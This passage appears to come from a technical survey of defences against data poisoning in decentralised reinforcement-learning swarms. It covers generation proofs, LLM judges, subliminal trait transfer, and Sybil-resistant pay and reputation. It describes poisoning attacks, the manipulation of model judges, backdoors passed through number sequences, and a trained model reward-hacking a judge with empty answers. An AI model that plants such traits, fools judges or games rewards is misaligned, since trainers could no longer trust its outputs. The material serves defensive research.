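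Any token in the top 50 passes this check, whether its probability is 90 per cent or one in 10,000. With 50 choices at each of ten positions, an attacker has about $10^{17}$ possible sequences, some of which may serve the attacker's purpose. Blagoev and colleagues did not test an attacker who chose a phrase to fit the filter. The logit defence and the percentile test could complement each other, because the logit defence catches a single impossible token and the percentile test catches too many improbable ones.

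### Exact replay

A stronger check would repeat the generation and require the same tokens. A program chooses tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, but its random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed. If the validator knows the seed and computes exactly the same probabilities, it can work out which token an honest node would have chosen at every position. It would then detect any altered token, including the 5 in the false sum.

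This requires machines to produce results that are identical to the last bit. Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at Gensyn, built RepOps, a software library that makes different graphics processors carry out additions in the same order. It slows large matrix multiplications, the main operation in a language model, by less than 30 per cent. Generation and training with a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters both took around 60 per cent longer on an A100. Every node in a swarm would bear this overhead, whereas TOPLOC's proofs added about 1 per cent for INTELLECT-2's workers.

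Blagoev and colleagues argue that replay with RepOps could be a perfect defence in a homogeneous swarm, but they did not implement it. Replay would not stop their length attack if nodes could choose their own seeds. In that attack, the malicious node generated 80 completions per question and shared the longest correct one. With replay in place, it could still try 80 seeds and publish the longest answer, which would pass because the agreed model did generate it. The swarm would therefore have to assign the seeds, for example by calculating them from the node's address and the question, much as INTELLECT-2 selected its prompts. Each node would then have only one valid completion for each assigned seed.

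To keep replay efficient, the validator would process the finished text in parallel, but the contributor computed the same probabilities one token at a time. The two methods would have to give identical results, so the software must add numbers in the same order in both.

Arun and colleagues designed RepOps to settle disputes between machines. In Verde, a client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their results differ, a referee asks them for short fingerprints of their intermediate states and finds the step at which they first diverged. The referee then finds the first operation in that step where they differ and recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. In a dispute over a training run, providers that had saved 20 checkpoints would repeat less than 6 per cent of the run to locate the step.

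With Verde, the client gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest. If all of them are dishonest, the referee may accept a wrong result. Verde also at least doubles the computation, since two providers do the whole job. For shared completions, a trusted validator that can run the model needs much less computation. Verde makes more sense when the referee lacks the computing power to run the model, for instance when it is a program on a blockchain.

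Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust anyone, but in early 2025 Arun and colleagues estimated that they take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original work. They cite an example in which proving one pass through a model with only 125 million parameters took over a minute.

### Validators that nobody trusts

INTELLECT-2 relied on trusted validators. In VeriLLM, the validators are strangers, like the contributors, so they might skip the checks. A validator that approved everything would usually be right, because most contributors are honest.

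Wang and colleagues require each validator to compute the hidden states and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them before it knows which values it will have to reveal. The system then picks random entries, and the validator must reveal its values there and prove that they match the fingerprint. If a validator invents values instead of computing them, and a share $\alpha$ of them are wrong, it passes $n$ such tests with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^n$. With $\alpha$ at 20 per cent, 62 tests reduce this probability to below one in a million.

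In trials on ten nodes, VeriLLM detected more than 99.9 per cent of quantised models, more than 99.8 per cent of forged outputs and every completion that stopped too early. To guard against text from a smaller model, validators also compute the agreed model's most likely token and compare it with the token in the text.

This defence would not work in a GRPO swarm as it stands, because it assumes that the model always picks the most likely token. Such a model would produce the same completion every time for a given prompt, so every advantage would be zero. GRPO needs random sampling, and validators would need shared seeds and closely reproducible probabilities to check each sampled token.

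### Comparing reported probabilities

Statistical tests avoid the need for exact agreement. Singh (2025), in *LOGIC*, describes one from Inference.net, a company that runs a decentralised network for generating text. For each token, the contributor reports the probabilities of the most likely choices, which standard software already computes. The validator recomputes them at ten or more random positions and pools the values that appear on both lists. It then applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

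$$D=\sup_x\left|F_{\text{contributor}}(x)-F_{\text{validator}}(x)\right|$$

A small gap gives a p-value near 1. The validator accepts the contributor if the p-value is at least 0.95.

| What the contributor ran | p-value |
|---|---|
| Agreed model, 3 billion parameters, on an H100 or RTX 4090 | above 0.999 |
| Same model, quantised to 8 bits | about 0.150 |
| Related model, 1 billion parameters | about 0.006 |

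The company's test used 10,000 prompts and separated honest and dishonest contributors completely. The p-value threshold of 0.95 is an empirical cut-off, not a 95 per cent confidence level in the usual sense. Two independent samples from the same distribution would give a p-value above 0.95 only about one time in 20, but honest contributors score close to 1 because the validator recomputes the same numbers instead of drawing new ones. The threshold may therefore need adjusting for other models and hardware, and Singh expects that it will for other kinds of quantisation.

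Singh presents LOGIC as resistant to contributors that write the text with a smaller model. This holds if they report the smaller model's probabilities, as the dishonest contributors in the test apparently did. But a contributor could run the finished text through the agreed model and report that model's probabilities, which would match the validator's. Some miners in grail-v0 did this with hidden states. To catch this, the validator must also check whether the tokens in the text are plausible choices under those probabilities, as the percentile test in grail-v0 does.

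The reports are also larger than TOPLOC's proofs. At 25 to 31 bytes per token, the reports for a 1,000-token completion would take up 25 to 31 kilobytes, compared with about 8 kilobytes for the proofs.

### Known weights and selected samples

These checks only work if the validator has the right version of the contributor's weights. That is manageable when a central trainer publishes one model. INTELLECT-2's servers kept the last five versions, and the system usually rejected completions from older ones.

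In SAPO, every node's weights change in every round. To check seven peers with half a billion parameters each, a node would have to download about seven gigabytes per round to verify 32 completions totaling perhaps 64 kilobytes. Even this would achieve little, because the peers choose their own weights. An attacker could train its model to write the planted phrase, publish the weights, and pass every check with genuine output. Generation checks are therefore useful mainly in homogeneous swarms, where contributors don't choose the weights.

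A check can only establish that a completion came from the agreed model, and such a completion can still be harmful. If 1 per cent of the model's correct completions show an unwanted behaviour, an attacker can generate about 100 correct completions for each one it shares, choosing only those that show the behaviour, and every shared completion will have a valid proof. Once honest nodes have learnt to show the behaviour 10 per cent of the time, the attacker needs to generate only about ten for each one it shares.

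## Checking what a sample says

A content check examines the text regardless of which model wrote it, so it also works in a heterogeneous swarm. Recomputing the reward takes almost no compute, less than any other content check. The receiving node extracts the final answer, compares it with the reference answer and ignores any score the sender reported. This catches wrong answers, broken formatting and false claims of success. Every node in SAPO recomputes rewards this way, and grail-v0's validators do so for the completions they sample.

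How much this check catches depends on the scoring rule. In their mathematics runs, Blagoev and colleagues gave the full reward if the correct answer appeared anywhere between the answer markers, so "54 cows" counted as 54. Taken literally, this rule would also reward an answer field that listed every number from 1 to 100.

For programming tasks, recomputing the reward means running untrusted code, which a node should do only in an isolated environment. That environment can also filter out poisoned samples. In the code attack, the poisoned programs imported the attacker's library, so they could print the right answer only if the honest nodes running them had installed it. A node that installed only approved libraries would have given these programs no reward.

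Local scoring fails if the sender also supplied a false reference answer. A node that cannot look up or recompute the answer can have its own model answer the question several times, then drop the question if the most common answer differs from the reference. But on hard questions the model's most common answer is often wrong, so this test would discard many sound questions that the model could have learnt from.

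Discarding samples with unusual rewards would not help either. Such defences come from federated learning, where participants exchange numerical model updates and an outlier may indicate an attack. Blagoev and colleagues point out that correct completions are also outliers early in training, and the model needs them to improve.

### A second model as judge

None of these checks reads the reasoning. Blagoev and colleagues therefore had each honest node run a separate model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, as a judge of all the completions it gathered. The prompt tells the judge to examine every sentence and calculation, write a criticism, and finish with yes or no. It should answer no if the completion contains a false calculation or anything irrelevant. The node converts the verdict into 1 or 0 and multiplies it by the verifiable reward:

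$$r_i = r_{\text{verifiable}}\times r_{\text{judge}}$$

The check returns a yes-or-no verdict rather than a ranking because most honest completions are gibberish early in training, so a well-written poisoned solution would rank near the top.

Setting the reward to zero has a stronger effect than discarding the sample. In a group with three poisoned completions, three correct honest ones and six honest failures, each poisoned completion has an advantage of 1 without the judge. If the judge rejects all three, their advantage becomes −0.58, and training pushes the model away from them.

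The same happens to honest work that the judge rejects by mistake. A group of 12 honest completions that are all correct normally has no effect on training. If the judge rejects three of them, those three get an advantage of −1.73 and the other nine get 0.58, so everything the model learns from this group comes from the judge's mistakes.

Blagoev and colleagues measured how often the judge was wrong by giving it 100 poisoned completions from each of two attacks, four times each, along with correct solutions from the GSM8K dataset. They also tried judges of other sizes and a prompt that asked for a verdict without written reasoning.

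| Judge | False sum accepted | Inserted phrase accepted | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, with reasoning | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion, without reasoning | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion, with reasoning | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion, with reasoning | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

Written reasoning helped most in detecting the inserted phrase, probably because a judge that gives only a verdict can overlook a harmless-looking remark in a correct solution. The 32-billion-parameter judge was the best at recognising false sums and honest solutions, but its criticism often didn't mention the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models focus on the task and ignore irrelevant additions. All the judges came from one family of models released in 2024, so the results may not hold for newer models.

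The verdicts also depended on how the judge sampled tokens. Always taking the most likely token worked very poorly, and sampling from more than the ten most likely let too many attacks through by chance.

### What the judge stopped in training

In the training runs, the judge with written reasoning stopped the inserted phrase completely. At an acceptance rate of 3.75 per cent, about 360 of the attacker's 9,600 completions would still have passed over 100 iterations. These completions probably had little effect because the sharing was horizontal, so the same groups also contained many rejected copies of the phrase. Those copies pushed the model away from the phrase whenever another completion in the group earned a reward.

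The false sum spread until about iteration 50, and then the honest models unlearned it. Blagoev and colleagues do not explain the delay, but vertical sharing may have contributed. When the judge rejects every completion in a group written by the attacker, all the rewards are zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. If one poisoned completion in a group of 12 passes by mistake and the other 11 earn nothing, its advantage is 3.32. Corrections come mainly from groups written by honest nodes, and only once their models have started to produce the false sum.

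The paper reports that the judge prevented the code attack perfectly, but Blagoev and colleagues write in their summary on Gensyn's blog that they did not successfully use the judge on programming tasks because code is difficult to assess. The claim for mathematics is therefore better supported.

### How much poison remains

A judge's acceptance rates do not directly show how clean the accepted data is, because this also depends on how many samples were poisoned to begin with. If a share $m$ of the samples is malicious, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of the malicious samples and a share $h$ of the honest ones, the poisoned share of what it accepts is

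$$\frac{m\,a}{m\,a+(1-m)\,h}$$

The following table applies this to the four-node swarm, where 96 of 384 completions per iteration (25 per cent) were malicious. It assumes that all honest completions are correct and that the judge treats them like the GSM8K solutions.

| Judge | Poisoned share of accepted data: false sum | Poisoned share of accepted data: phrase | Honest completions lost, of 288 |
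|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, with reasoning | 0.7% | 1.6% | 73 |
| 14 billion, without reasoning | 6.4% | 23% | 14 |
| 7 billion, with reasoning | 2.9% | 13% | 48 |
| 32 billion, with reasoning | 0.4% | 11% | 12 |

Without written reasoning, the judge hardly helps against the phrase, lowering the poisoned share only from 25 to 23 per cent. With reasoning, it removes about 92 of the 96 poisoned completions, but also rejects 73 honest ones. It would reject honest completions at the same rate in a swarm without an attacker, about 97 of 384.

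The accepted data is less clean early in training. Only completions with correct answers earn a reward, and the attacker's are always correct. If a tenth of honest completions are correct, the poisoned share of rewarded completions rises from 1.6 to 14 per cent for the phrase, even with the reasoning judge. Poisoned samples also have the most influence in this period.

### What the judge costs

Blagoev and colleagues do not report how much computation the judge used, but a rough estimate is possible because the arithmetic per token grows with the number of parameters. Suppose that a model with 1.5 billion parameters writes a completion of 300 tokens. The judge reads 600 tokens, including its instructions and the question, and writes a criticism of 200 tokens. It develops three candidate texts side by side, as in the experiments, so it processes about 1,200 tokens in total. The judge would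 then need

$$\frac{1{,}200\times 14}{300\times 1.5}\approx 37$$

times as much arithmetic as it took to generate the completion. If three honest nodes each run their own judge, the swarm spends about 110 times as much. At two bytes per parameter, the judge also takes up 28 gigabytes of memory, compared with three for the model being trained, which rules out most laptops.

The relative overhead falls as the trained model grows. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the factor would be about 1.75 under the same assumptions. Blagoev and colleagues argue that a judge with 14 billion parameters is enough for a trained model of any size, partly because many malicious completions are engineered texts that no model generated. But they tested this judge on school-level problems, and it could miss a false step in a harder proof if it cannot follow the argument. They also acknowledge that some tasks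 and languages may have no adequate judge.

A node can save work by judging only completions with correct answers, since the others earn nothing. If a tenth of honest completions are correct, the node has to judge about 125 of the 384.

### Why a model cannot learn to judge its own samples

A node could avoid the extra model by judging samples with the model it is training. Blagoev and colleagues tried this against the false sum, and it failed. In the first iterations, the models wrote mostly gibberish and rarely answered yes or no. Later, in every experiment, they answered only yes, so they accepted all the malicious completions.

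This happened because the reward measures whether the solution is correct, not whether it was right to accept it. The node cannot identify the poisoned samples, so it cannot reward a correct rejection. Accepting everything also maximises the recorded reward, because a correct completion scores 1 with a yes and 0 with a no.

To train the model to reject poisoned samples, the node would have to reward correct verdicts on samples whose status it already knew, such as poisoned ones it had made itself. Blagoev and colleagues did not test this. An unchanging copy of the original model would not drift towards answering yes, but it would still have the weaknesses of a very small judge.

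### Length limits

The judge did not stop the length attack. The attack's samples were correct and relevant, and Blagoev and colleagues think they are practically impossible to distinguish from honest long answers. They recommend setting a maximum length for each task.

A length limit caps the damage, but the attack can continue below it. Suppose a node rejects any answer longer than 95 per cent of the model's own correct answers. An attacker who generates 80 answers per question can still share the longest one under the limit, which pulls the average length towards the limit. If the node recalculated the limit from recent answers, the limit would rise with them. A limit calculated before training avoids this, but it may penalise a model that has learnt to solve harder problems with longer reasoning.

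### Scoring steps or tokens

A finer-grained reward could penalise the false step in a completion without rejecting the rest. For arithmetic, a program could find and recompute every equation in the text, which would catch "2 + 2 = 5" without a judge. But it would miss the same error written in words, such as Blagoev and colleagues' example of adding two cows and two pigs to get five animals. It would also miss a stray phrase.

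Token-level rewards would in principle solve this problem. If a 300-token solution contained a five-token planted phrase, training could discourage those five tokens and still reinforce the other 295. Blagoev and colleagues suggest this as future work in their blog summary, but their paper calls it impractical because it requires a model that can already judge the task token by token.

A token-level scorer's errors would at least do less damage, because training could ignore only the flagged tokens. If the scorer wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest tokens, this would remove an average of three tokens from a 300-token solution, whereas rejecting every solution with a flagged token would discard about 95 per cent of honest ones. An attacker could still succeed if the scorer missed the planted phrase, because the phrase would then receive the solution's positive advantage.

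### Judges under deliberate manipulation

An attacker might find text that causes the judge to accept a poisoned completion. Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave it to future work. Research on model judges in other settings suggests that the risk is serious. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies on the subject and concludes that model judges have significant vulnerabilities.

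Judges can fail even when they have the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that compare a response with a reference solution and supply the reward for training. Many of them, including leading commercial models, sometimes approved responses with no content. In one training run, the model learnt to write a few empty words instead of solving the problem, and the judge kept rewarding it. This would be less of a danger in a swarm where a program also checks the final answer, because an empty response would get no reward even if the judge approved it. The danger is greater if the judge replaces the program, for example on open-ended tasks.

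Zhao and colleagues found that larger judges were often easier to fool, and that written reasoning or a majority vote among several verdicts did not reliably help. In *Hail to the Thief*, by contrast, written reasoning greatly improved the judge. Both results can hold because reasoning may help a judge notice an irrelevant phrase without protecting it from text chosen to mislead it. Retraining was more effective. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 empty responses, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the empty responses in the tests, including kinds absent from the training data. The tests do not show that these judges would resist a different form of manipulation.

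How easily a judge can be manipulated also depends on the task. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 methods of manipulation and eight defences. In one set of tests, judges had to choose between a good reference answer and a manipulated poor one. The judges failed to choose the reference in 74 per cent of comparisons for code summaries and about 30 per cent for mathematics, where the rate ranged from 7 per cent for one judge to 60 per cent for another.

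The defences often reject honest contributions too. On translation tasks, manipulation raised the judge's score in about 60 per cent of cases without a defence. A separate model for detecting manipulated text reduced this to 27 per cent, but accepted only two thirds of honest inputs. If a swarm combined a detector like this with the reasoning judge, and their errors were independent, only about half of the honest solutions would pass both.

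Some weaknesses in judges appear without any manipulation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined runs in which model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software, claimed success but had failed. On one benchmark, no judge scored above 0.65 at separating these runs from real successes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges treated longer sequences of actions as evidence of completion, which would favour needlessly long samples. Supporting text can also make a false claim more convincing. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 recognised 95 per cent of the most difficult false claims at first, but only 25 per cent after it saw misleading evidence refined over five rounds.

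### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Even a perfect reader might miss some harmful samples, because a model can pass on a trait through text that has no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it write sequences of numbers. They remove everything except the numbers and train a "student" model on what remains. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before training.

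The effect depends on the two models having the same origin. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, cite a theorem by Cloud and colleagues: if teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A simplified version shows why the subject of the text does not matter. Let the student have weights $\theta$ and the teacher $\theta+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small and includes the trait. On any text, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. If the student reduces the squared difference with a small step of size $\eta$, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The component of this change in the teacher's direction is

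$$\Delta^{\top}\!\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. With a different starting model, the weights have no such common reference point.

The effect extends beyond simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on the teachers' number sequences answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and on none of the others. In another experiment, a student's tendency to cheat in a chess environment rose from 10.9 to 58.3 per cent.

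In both cases, the students learnt from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens, which contain much more information than the text alone. A swarm usually shares only text. When students trained on text, the French backdoor first appeared after about 3.4 million examples, more than 50 times the 64,000 external completions a SAPO node used in its best configuration. But text passed on a skill much more easily when the student already partly had it. One student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent after it trained on 11,000 answers that a teacher good at this task gave to unrelated instructions. The same method had no effect on a student from a different model family.

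Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. It also weakened or vanished when the instructions at the start of the prompt differed between training and testing. Dubiński and colleagues trained all their students with LoRA, so their results do not contradict the finding about full training. Swarm nodes that use LoRA to save memory may therefore be more exposed than nodes that train the whole model.

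### What this means for a homogeneous swarm

Generation checks in a homogeneous swarm rely on shared weights, which also meet the main condition for subliminal learning. Many heterogeneous swarms may meet it too. SAPO's eight models started as identical copies, and nodes in an open swarm often download the same public model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found weaker transfer between different models and attributed this to model-specific parts of the signal.

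None of these experiments used GRPO or a swarm, and the theorem concerns imitation. GRPO also pushes the model away from low-reward completions. If one modified model generates a whole group, the effect of any hidden pattern common to its correct and incorrect completions should largely cancel out. The model being trained would pick up the pattern mainly if completions containing it received higher rewards than the others in their group. An attacker with the correct answers could arrange this, especially early in training. The danger is probably greatest for a node that imitates peers' solutions directly, as in Liu and colleagues' rule of borrowing after failure, because direct imitation is closest to what the experiments tested.

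Generation checks might catch a sender that uses a modified model, but this is also untested. A slightly modified copy could produce tokens that are also likely under the agreed model, and so might pass every check except exact replay with assigned seeds. Without assigned seeds, an attacker might also select genuine outputs of the agreed model that carry a hidden signal. Egan and colleagues cite work that found subsets with subliminal effects in otherwise harmless datasets.

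Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the student's weights instead of in the text. They fine-tune separate copies of the same base model on several datasets from one teacher, each for a different task, and compare the changes in the weights. The useful skills vary from task to task, but a trait should change the weights in much the same way each time. Their method averages the changes and gives less weight to directions that vary a lot:

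$$\hat{u}\propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and $S$ measures how the changes vary between datasets. Exaggerating the direction $\hat{u}$ in a model makes the trait visible, and removing it suppresses the trait. In tests with animal preferences, this worked without knowing the trait in advance and with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. The method always returns some direction, however, so a person still has to examine whether it represents a harmful trait. A swarm node would also need several sets of samples that it knew came from the same sender, and would have to train a separate copy of the model on each.

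## Identity, pay and reputation: judging the contributor instead of the sample

A swarm can also filter by sender. It can ban a node that has cheated, fine it, pay it less or give its samples less weight, without having to recognise every bad sample the node sends. But a node that can return under a new name escapes these sanctions, and a party with many names can outvote everyone else.

### Why votes and per-node limits fail

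*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that a computer that knows its peers only through messages cannot reliably distinguish one party with ten identities from ten parties, unless a central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party. Some systems rely on such an authority implicitly. For example, a system that recognises nodes by their internet addresses depends on the organisations that allocate those addresses.

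In Blagoev and colleagues' four-node swarm, the attacker supplied 25 per cent of the completions. If every node had the same limit, the attacker could supply 75 per cent by registering as nine nodes alongside the three honest ones. It would need only four identities to outvote the honest nodes on which nodes to exclude. Extra identities can also increase an attacker's share of the pay. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) calculates that $K$ false identities that just pass a quality threshold alongside $n$ honest participants collect $K/(n+K)$ of the reward pool. They would collect less if pay rose with quality and the honest work was better.

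Without an authority, a computer can demand a resource from each identity, such as the solution to a puzzle that takes a known amount of computation. Douceur proves that this has several limits:

- A party with 50 times the resources of the weakest node that the network admits can pass as 50 nodes. In grail-v0, the most productive miner generated about 55 times as many completions as the standard software on one A100.
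- If the network tests identities one after another, a party can reuse the same computer for each test. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) includes a comparison system in which each new identity costs five seconds of processor time. At that price, one processor could create 1,000 identities in about 83 minutes.
- If existing identities can vouch for new ones, an attacker with enough identities to meet the requirement can admit any number of others.
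- If honest nodes test newcomers at different times, even a weak attacker can show a different identity to each group of nodes. With 1,000 honest nodes and ten vouchers per newcomer, it could obtain 100 identities.

### What an identity costs in practice

Gensyn's RL Swarm required little proof of identity. A user signed in with an email address, and the software created a blockchain account and a key for the node. One account could hold many nodes, which showed that they belonged together, but a user could also create separate accounts with different email addresses.

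INTELLECT-2 had more entry requirements. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, its software checked the worker's processor, memory and storage, uploaded these details to a directory, and registered the worker on a shared ledger. A central server then sent a signed invitation, which the ledger had to validate before the worker could contribute. The operators could fine and evict workers that sent bad files, and could also block them at the firewall of the servers that distributed the weights. Without new weights, a blocked worker's completions would soon be too old to use.

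These steps make it easy to remove an identity but do less to stop its owner from creating another. The hardware check ran on the contributor's own machine, where modified software might give false answers. Cryptographic addresses also cost almost nothing to create. Since INTELLECT-2 derived each worker's questions from its address, an attacker could calculate the questions for many addresses in advance and register the address with the most favorable ones.

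Networks can raise the price of an identity in several ways, each with its own weakness.

| Requirement | What it limits | How one party could still get many identities |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Accidental duplicates | Open more accounts |
| Hardware | Identities per machine | Rent, simulate or hijack machines |
| Stake, a deposit that the network can confiscate | Identities per unit of money | Spend more |
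| Proof of personhood | Identities per human being | Buy or borrow other people's identities |

*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) argues that splitting one contribution among several identities is never profitable if each identity must deposit at least the basic reward and also pay a fee to prove itself. The calculation treats the whole deposit as a cost. But if honest-looking identities eventually get their deposits back, they lose only the use of the money for a while, and the fee has to provide most of the deterrent.

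Proof of personhood would prevent a rich party from buying more identities from the network. But Douceur notes that methods for establishing human identities online generally depend on direct contact in the physical world, which is hard to combine with letting anyone join from anywhere. The network would also have to limit each person to one node, or to a fixed number, which would exclude honest contributors with many machines.

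The hardware requirement has failed in practice. In April 2024, io.net, a network that rents out computing power, faced a flood of fake graphics processors. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* quotes the chief executive as saying that about 1.8 million fake processors had tried to connect to collect rewards. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* adds that some people were selling virtualised processors for this purpose. The network had recently reported more than half a million nodes, but the company said its tests had verified only 120,000. These figures come from the company, which had an interest in blaming outsiders.

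Separate physical machines don't guarantee independent contributors either, because one group can control many of them. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the operators of Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, disrupted the anonymity network I2P when they tried to add 700,000 of those devices to it.

Neither network trained language models. Templar Research designed grail-v0's pay to discourage identity splitting, but it gives no count of miners under common control.

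### When random audits deter fraud

If a network can make penalties stick, it does not need to check every sample. Suppose that a contributor receives pay $R$ for a piece of work that costs $c$ to do honestly. Faking it saves $s$. A validator checks the work with probability $q$, and a contributor that it catches loses the pay and also a penalty $P$. The expected profits are

$$\text{honest: } R-c,\qquad \text{fake: } (1-q)R-qP-(c-s)$$

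so honesty pays better when

$$q(R+P)>s$$

With $R=1$ and $s=0.8$, the validator has to check more than 80 per cent of the work if the only sanction is lost pay. With a penalty of $P=9$, it needs to check only 8 per cent. A penalty of this size requires a deposit or something else that the cheat cannot abandon. If a cheat can leave and return under a new identity for free, $P$ is effectively zero.

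The contributor must also be unable to predict which work the validator will check. Jaghouar and colleagues rely on this in INTELLECT-2, whose validators choose files at random after the workers have submitted them. Checks also make mistakes. If a check catches a share $d$ of fakes and wrongly fails a share $f$ of honest work, the condition becomes

$$q(d-f)(R+P)>s$$

With a penalty of 9, a check that catches half of all fakes and never fails honest work would have to cover 16 per cent of the work instead of 8.

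Sometimes several machines produce a completion together, and if it is bad, the network has to decide which machine to punish. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) describes a run in which each machine held only part of a model. If the final output passed, the whole group received credit. If it failed, validators replayed the stages in order and withheld the reward from the first machine that had produced a wrong result.

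None of this deters a contributor that wants to do damage. A poisoner may save no work, so its gain is the value $B$ that it places on the planted behaviour. If $B$ is 100 and the penalty is 9, its expected loss can't exceed 10 even if the validator checks everything. At an audit rate of 8 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 1,249 to deter it. These figures apply only if the check detects the poison. A poisoner that selects genuine outputs of the agreed model passes every generation check and is paid for them. Audits that do detect poison can limit how many samples get through before a ban, and deposits can make each new attempt more expensive.

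### Bans and pay in grail-v0

Templar Research treats a failed hidden-state proof as a hard failure, which triggers an immediate ban of about two hours. Failing the token-probability test is a soft failure, which triggers the same ban only if it happens often enough within one window.

The soft rule is necessary because honest completions can fail the probability test. If, for example, 2 per cent of them failed and the validator sampled 50, an honest miner would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one failure. Requiring ten failures for a ban would reduce the chance of an undeserved ban to about one in 20 million. But a miner could then tamper with a tenth of its completions and usually escape, since the validator would expect only about six failures.

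A two-hour ban costs a miner the profit from about 20 windows. If the miner earns 1 per window and honest work costs 0.9, that is 20 × 0.1, or 2. If cheating saves 0.8, the audit inequality then requires a detection rate of about 27 per cent per window. If the miner can return at once under another identity, the ban costs no more than a new registration.

To discourage splitting, Templar Research makes each miner's weight proportional to the fourth power of its share of the valid completions:

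$$w_i\propto\left(\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\right)^4$$

where $c_i$ is the number of completions from miner $i$. A miner that divides its output equally between two identities has a raw weight of $2\times(1/2)^4$, or one eighth of what it had before. Templar Research calls splitting "strictly unprofitable". But the miner's pay depends on its weight relative to everyone else's, and a dominant miner loses much less.

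| Output before splitting | Other miners | Pay with one identity | Pay with two identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nine with 10% each | 10% | 1.4% |
| 50% | Five with 10% each | 99.2% | 94.0% |

The fourth power also concentrates production. The top miner's 55-fold lead in output gives it almost nine million times the weight. If this miner competed with 20 others running the standard software on one A100 each, it would supply 73 per cent of the completions and receive practically all the pay, so the others would have little reason to stay. The trainer would then depend on one contributor. If that contributor turned malicious, its share of the samples would be far above the 25 per cent that was enough for Blagoev and colleagues' attacks to succeed.

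One advantage of having few large producers is that validators can check each of them more thoroughly and each has more income to lose. A smaller exponent might be a reasonable compromise. With an exponent of 1.5, a miner that split in two would still keep only 71 per cent of its raw weight, but the top miner would have about 400 times the weight of a standard one instead of nine million times.

Stake also concentrates power over scoring. Bittensor, the network on which grail-v0 ran, combines the scores of different validators and gives more influence to those with more stake. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed data from March 2023 to February 2025 on the network's 64 active subnets, the separate markets into which it is divided. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held about 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent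 of wallets held enough stake for a majority. Among miners, pay correlated much more strongly with stake (0.50 to 0.80) than with the scores validators gave their work (0.10 to 0.30).

Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project. Their data end just before a major change to how Bittensor values subnets. They recommend capping how much of each wallet's stake counts. A large holder could evade this cap by splitting its stake among several wallets, which is a form of the Sybil attack Douceur described.

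### Reputation

A reputation score summarises a node's past conduct, often as a moving average that gives recent behaviour more weight. For example, a validator might update a node's score $r$ after every window with

$$r_{\text{new}}=0.9\,r_{\text{old}}+0.1\,x$$

where $x$ is 1 if the node passed its checks and 0 if it failed. A new node that starts at zero needs 16 good windows to reach 0.8, or a little over an hour and a half in grail-v0. A good reputation is worth protecting because it brings future pay, so it works like a penalty that a node loses by cheating.

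A node can also build a reputation and then exploit it. It could behave well for 16 windows, then send poisoned completions with the influence of a trusted node. Or it could cheat in every tenth window. Even if the validator caught it every time, its score would move between about 0.85 and 0.94, above a threshold of 0.8. Scores that fall quickly and recover slowly make this harder, but they also punish honest nodes more for an occasional fault. Reputation offers little protection near the announced end of a training run, because it has little future value to the node.

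Timing is also a problem at the start of a run, when poisoned completions can have the most influence and nobody has had time to earn a reputation. A swarm could begin with contributors known from earlier runs and admit strangers later, but that would make it less open.

How a swarm treats newcomers also determines whether a bad reputation matters. If new nodes start with a better score than a node that has cheated, the cheater can register again under a new identity, but if they start with almost no influence, honest newcomers must work for a while before their samples count. OpenCLAW-Nexus gives every new identity a reputation of 0.5 and weights votes on model updates by reputation. In its experiments, this method identified good and bad updates better than the five-second puzzle did, because new false identities had no record of useful work. The experiments did not test attackers that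 do useful work first. An attacker that can create enough identities may also still outvote honest nodes if every new identity has some weight.

### Paying for measured usefulness

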